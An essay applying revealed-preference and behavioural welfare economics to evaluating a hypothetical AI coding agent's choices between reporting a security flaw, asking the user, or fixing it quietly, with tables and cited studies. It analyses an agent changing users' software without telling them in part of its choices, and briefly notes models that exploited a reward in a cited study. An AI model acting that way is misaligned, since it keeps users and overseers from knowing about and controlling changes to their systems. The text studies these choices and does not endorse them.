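A coding agent finds a security flaw in a user's software. It can report the flaw to the company's security team (R), fix it quietly (F) or ask the user what to do (A). The evaluator offers it every menu many times, shuffling the options, and records how often it picks each one:

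| Menu | Report (R) | Fix quietly (F) | Ask (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, F | 70% | 30% | |
| R, A | 60% | | 40% |
| F, A | | 35% | 65% |
| R, F, A | 35% | 10% | 55% |

The pairwise choices give a consistent ranking of R, then A, then F, and they nearly fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the odds of 1.5 to 1 for R over A and about 1.9 to 1 for A over F imply that the agent would pick R over F 74% of the time, and it does so 70% of the time. An evaluator who tested only pairs would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

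Adding F to the menu of R and A raises A's share from 40% to 55%. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one, so no mixture of orderings could have produced these shares. The majority choices also violate condition alpha, because the agent usually picks A from all three options but R from the pair of R and A.

A rise of 15 percentage points is easy to miss with 20 replies per menu, because sampling error alone would often produce a gap that large. About 170 replies to each of the two menus would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

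The verdict also depends on how the evaluator turns shares into choices. Alpha fails if only the leading option counts as chosen. But if every option with at least 60% of the leader's share counts, R and A are both chosen whenever they appear together, F is never chosen, and an ordering with R and A tied above F rationalises all four menus. With a cut-off of 65%, R is no longer chosen from the menu of three, so condition beta fails. Publishing the shares lets readers try other cut-offs.

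### Ranking only what never reverses

Economists face the same difficulty when they want policy to respect people's choices but those choices are inconsistent. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks x above y only if the chooser never picks y when x is available. In the example, R and F appear together on two menus, and F has the majority on neither, so R ranks above F. A ranks above F for the same reason. R and A also appear together on two menus, but each has the majority on one, so they stay unranked.

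This relation need not be transitive. But if the data include a choice from every menu, it cannot contain a cycle, because no option could be chosen from a menu made up of only the options in the cycle.

The relation also never overrules a choice, meaning that it never ranks another option on a menu above the one chosen. An option can count as acceptable even on a menu where it isn't chosen, as A does against R. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. They accept that leaving with nothing might be best for her, since she chose it, and that strawberry might be best, since she chose it when the decision was easy. They also prove that any other relation that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs than theirs.

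An evaluator could therefore report that the coding agent favours both reporting and asking over a quiet fix, and that its choice between reporting and asking depends on whether a quiet fix is available.

Even this modest ranking relies on treating the majority reply as the agent's choice. The agent picks F over R 30% of the time, so the relation would rank nothing if every reply counted as a choice. Bernheim and Rangel distrust the general policy of following the usual choice and ignoring exceptions. One problem is that frequency depends on which situations the analyst counts, so an evaluator could strengthen any result by adding more versions of the prompt that produces it. Another is that people may choose best under rare conditions, for example if they usually misunderstand their options and only an unusually clear description corrects the mistake.

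### Menus and frames

Some conflicts come from how the options are presented. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, describe each choice problem by a menu and a frame. A frame is information the chooser can observe that affects the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are. Examples are the order of names on a ballot and an online shop's default product.

For the coding agent, the frame includes the order and labels of the options. Whether F is available is part of the menu, because it changes what the agent can do. An evaluator who confuses the two may see a menu effect that isn't there. For example, this could happen if the agent favours the last option and the evaluator always lists A last on the menu of three. If A's share rises by 15 points in every order and wording, presentation is a much less likely cause.

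Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. In their example, a matchmaker chooses a man for a particular woman. The right man may depend on who the woman is, so her identity is not a frame. Similarly, an agent that reports flaws in live software but not in a discarded test copy is responding to a relevant difference.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the features of an option from the conditions of the choice by asking what would change if someone else made the choice. A car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is a feature of the option, while the time when a person chooses is a condition of the choice. They accept that analysts may draw this distinction differently, and note that their method then shows where the disagreement comes from.

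Pooling choices across frames can hide a simple explanation for them. Salant and Rubinstein describe someone who ranks x above y and y above z, and who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. An observer who ignores mood will see the person choose sometimes x and sometimes z from all three, and either option from every pair. No preference relation rationalises these choices, even though one ordering and the person's mood explain them all. An evaluator should therefore record the choices in each frame separately before combining them.

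### Objections to the cautious ranking

Bernheim and Rangel's relation may rank very few pairs of options. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that it typically ranks fewer pairs as the data grow. One contrary choice removes a ranking, and no later choice can restore it. If the evaluator adds a prompt in which the user asks not to be disturbed, and the agent now picks F over A, the relation no longer ranks A above F. Evaluators who test less will therefore tend to have more rankings to report, which gives them an incentive to test too little.

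The relation also treats all choices as equally good evidence, unless the analyst discards some of them first. Bernheim and Rangel allow choices to be discarded when other evidence shows that the chooser misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be run over. Similarly, the analyst could discard a choice by the coding agent if its written reasoning shows that it took "ask the user" to mean emailing every customer.

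Which menu the evaluator discards can determine the result. The coding agent's ranking is R, A, F if the evaluator discards the menu of three, and A, R, F if the evaluator discards the pair of R and A. The evaluator could defend either choice, since short menus are easier to understand and long ones may be closer to real use. If the evaluator decides after seeing the data, the ranking may reflect the evaluator's preferences more than the agent's.

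A person can rank one option above another every time and still prefer the second, if they make a particular kind of mistake. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Both rankings put b above a. Suppose that whenever this person mistakenly reverses two options, they also reverse everything in between. Their true ranking could then be c, a, b, d, if they swapped a and b the first time and reversed the whole list the second. The only other possibility is d, a, b, c, which also puts a above b.

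Rubinstein and Salant therefore want analysts to state how they think choices go wrong, check that account against the data, and use it to infer the true ranking. *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014) also argues for starting from a model of the chooser. This approach can rank options that Bernheim and Rangel would leave unranked. With language models, though, nobody knows which account is right. An evaluator who thinks long menus confuse the coding agent will trust its choice from the pair and put R above A. An evaluator who thinks the agent overlooks the user's wishes until a quiet fix is on the menu will put A first.

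Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends Bernheim and Rangel's caution. She argues against the idea that inconsistent people have a consistent ordering hidden behind their choices. If this ordering is a state of mind they already have, then they act against their own better judgement whenever they are inconsistent, which is implausible. If it is only what they would want under ideal conditions, it may not represent their actual interests. When two conflicting choices both deserve respect, she would accept that neither option can be said to serve the person better. Her argument seems at least as strong for the coding agent, since the four menus give no evidence of a hidden ranking of R and A.

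Someone who needs a complete ranking can still calculate one. Chambers and Hayashi, in *Choice and individual welfare*, study rules that turn choice frequencies into a full ranking, and they regard any such rule as subjective. The coding agent's ranking, for example, depends on how the evaluator weights the menus. If the three menus that contain each option count equally, the average shares are 55% for R, 53% for A and 25% for F, so R comes first. If the evaluator counts the three-option menu twice because the agent will face it more often, A leads R by 54% to 50%.

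### Comparing an agent with its user

An evaluation may aim to find out whether an agent chooses as its user would. Karnysheva and colleagues define two standards for this. A choice function is partially aligned with a user if it preserves every strict preference the user has, and fully aligned if it also preserves every tie. For the person at the door in the rain, an agent that ranks the raincoat above the umbrella, and both above the jacket, is partially but not fully aligned. It will keep recommending the raincoat even though the person doesn't mind whether they take the raincoat or the umbrella.

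To apply these standards, Karnysheva and colleagues derive a relation from the agent's choices. They count x as at least as good as y if the agent takes x from some menu that contains y. For the coding agent's majority choices, this relation ranks R and A equally and F below both. The strict preferences are the same as Bernheim and Rangel's, but the conflict between R and A is now treated as a tie. By this definition, the agent's choices count as rational, although they violate alpha.

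The difference matters when the user is indifferent between R and A and prefers both to F. Judged by its majority choices, the coding agent would be fully aligned with this user, yet it would fix the flaw quietly 30% of the time when its only other option was to report it. Majority choices hide every violation that happens less than half the time, so a user who objects to quiet fixes needs to know the 30% rate.

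Karnysheva and colleagues measure partial alignment by the share of the user's strict preferences that the agent preserves. For full alignment they use a distance,

K = |D| + p|W|,

where D is the set of pairs that the agent ranks in the opposite order to the user, W is the set of pairs that are tied for one but not the other, and p is a penalty between 0 and 1. They set p to 0.5. If the user ranks A first, R second and F last, the coding agent preserves two of three strict preferences and has a distance of 0.5, because it ties R and A.

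The researchers tested the measures on a car assistant that had to decide which of 40 objects mattered most in 23 situations, such as driving to a park in the rain. The models were GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all from 2023. They asked the models about pairs of objects and used two methods to turn inconsistent answers into an ordering. One gave each object a point for every win and half a point for every tie. The other treated all the objects whose wins formed a cycle as tied.

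| Model | Method | Strict preferences preserved | Distance from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | points | 85% | 241.5 |
| GPT-4 | tied circles | 14% | 170.7 |
| Llama 2 | points | 68% | 254.1 |
| Llama 2 | tied circles | 1% | 176.9 |

Each method does better on one of the two measures. The researchers picked the best prompt for each measure, so the two GPT-4 scores for a method come from different prompts. With Llama 2, the second method put nearly all 40 objects in a single tied group, yet achieved that model's best distance. Replacing a strict preference with a tie adds half as much to the distance as reversing it, so an agent that expresses almost no preferences can score well. The first method would be better for someone who wanted reminders about the rain.

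The points method also preserved more of the user's strict preferences than the models' unprocessed answers did, 85% compared with 80% for GPT-4 and 68% compared with 21% for Llama 2. This is some evidence that making an agent's choices more consistent can bring them closer to what a user wants, at least when the user has an ordering.

### What the evaluation is for

An evaluator might want to forecast what an agent will do, decide whether to delegate decisions to it, or find out whether it has values or interests of its own. Each purpose calls for different data:

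| Purpose | Menus | Repeats | Concept of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting conduct | those the agent will face in use, at full length | enough to estimate each share, including rare choices | revealed |
| Delegating decisions | every menu the agent might face under the user's instructions | enough to put a limit on the rate of unacceptable choices | revealed, compared with the user's own preferences |
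| Attributing values or interests | overlapping menus, with varied costs, wordings and roles | enough to separate a real shift from noise in each condition | dispositional, with statements as further evidence |

An evaluator can forecast what a model will do without ranking its options, by reporting how often it chooses each option on each menu. When all three options are available, the forecast is that the coding agent will ask 55% of the time, report 35% of the time and make a quiet fix 10% of the time. If the developer then blocks quiet fixes, Luce's model, applied to the three-option rates, predicts that the agent will ask 61% of the time and report 39% of the time. The actual rates are 40% and 60%, which an evaluator can learn only by testing the agent with just those two options.

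Detecting rare choices requires more repeats. An agent that does something harmful 1% of the time has a 95% chance of doing it at least once in 300 replies, but only an 18% chance in 20. Testing longer lists of options may also reveal inconsistencies that don't appear with shorter ones. Chang and colleagues reanalysed the choice-overload data with 25 options and compared the result with 1,000 random selections of 13 options. The p-value was 0.14 for the full list and typically about 0.42 for the selections. Neither is strong evidence against a mixture of orderings, but the evidence from the full list was stronger.

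Defenders of coherence and of menu dependence can agree on these reports but disagree about untested menus. A defender of coherence would like to fit a few scores and use them everywhere. Buchanan and Foster give this approach some support: they trained attitudes to risk into a model, then recovered those attitudes from its choices on menus not used in training. A defender of menu dependence would look for a rule, such as "ask first if you have the power to change the software". An agent that follows such a rule is just as predictable, provided the forecaster has found the right rule.

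When a model makes decisions for a user, the evaluator also needs to know what the user wants, and users may describe their preferences badly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the instructions. Each then predicted the person's choices from 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. With only two of the person's past choices, the model predicted as well as it did with the instructions.

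The gap is small, and instructions were better for about a quarter of the people. But past choices helped most with people whose decisions departed furthest from expected utility theory. Such a person might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so expected utility theory can't fit both choices. An agent can therefore learn from choices that break the standard axioms. When participants judged which method worked better for them, they picked the better copy no more often than chance.

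An agent may also misread the options, like the diner who mistook wasabi for avocado cream. *Choice via AI* (2026) argues that a model of an AI agent's choices has to include how the agent transforms the information it receives. A delegator should check how the agent understands each option before comparing its choices with the user's.

Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since different roles may call for different answers. He reports that Wen (2025) found expert personas made models' budget choices much less consistent.

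On delegation, the two sides disagree about whether the coding agent has a fault. A defender of coherence can point out that whoever writes the menu of options can steer the agent. Adding the quiet fix cuts reporting from 60% to 35%, although the agent chooses it only 10% of the time. A manager who wanted fewer reports could get them by permitting quiet fixes. This is a good reason to train the agent to choose more consistently.

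A defender of menu dependence can reply that the power to change someone's software is itself a reason to consult them. A user who agrees would want the agent to switch from reporting to asking. Karnysheva and colleagues assume that the user has an ordering, so their measures cannot represent this user. The fairest way to settle this is to ask the user, before the test, whether the availability of a quiet fix should affect the choice between R and A. The switch is what the user asked for if they say yes and a fault if they say no, even if it looks sensible to someone else.

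Attributing values or interests is the purpose that requires the most evidence, because a value should affect the agent's choices even when the costs, wording and role change. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combined verbal tests with choices in which models could earn coins, to see how they traded reward against content they preferred. The paper concedes that some models may simply have picked whichever action earned more, though it says the differences between models make this less of a worry. Some models also refused the task or exploited the reward. The paper presents its findings as a proof of concept and leaves open whether language models have any welfare.

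Consistent choices would not settle that question either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats tests of revealed preference as diagnostics of a trained system, and says they do not show a stable utility function in the welfare economist's sense. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a chooser who would pass every such test while always taking the option that will make the chooser least happy.

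The four menus show at most that the coding agent tends to avoid quiet fixes. A defender of coherence would add that it has no settled preference between reporting and asking. A defender of menu dependence might say, more specifically, that it values consulting people before changing their work. Both descriptions fit the four menus, but the second also predicts what the agent will do elsewhere. If the agent has that value, it should ask more often whenever it can alter something, such as a user's files or calendar, even if the menu has no secret option.
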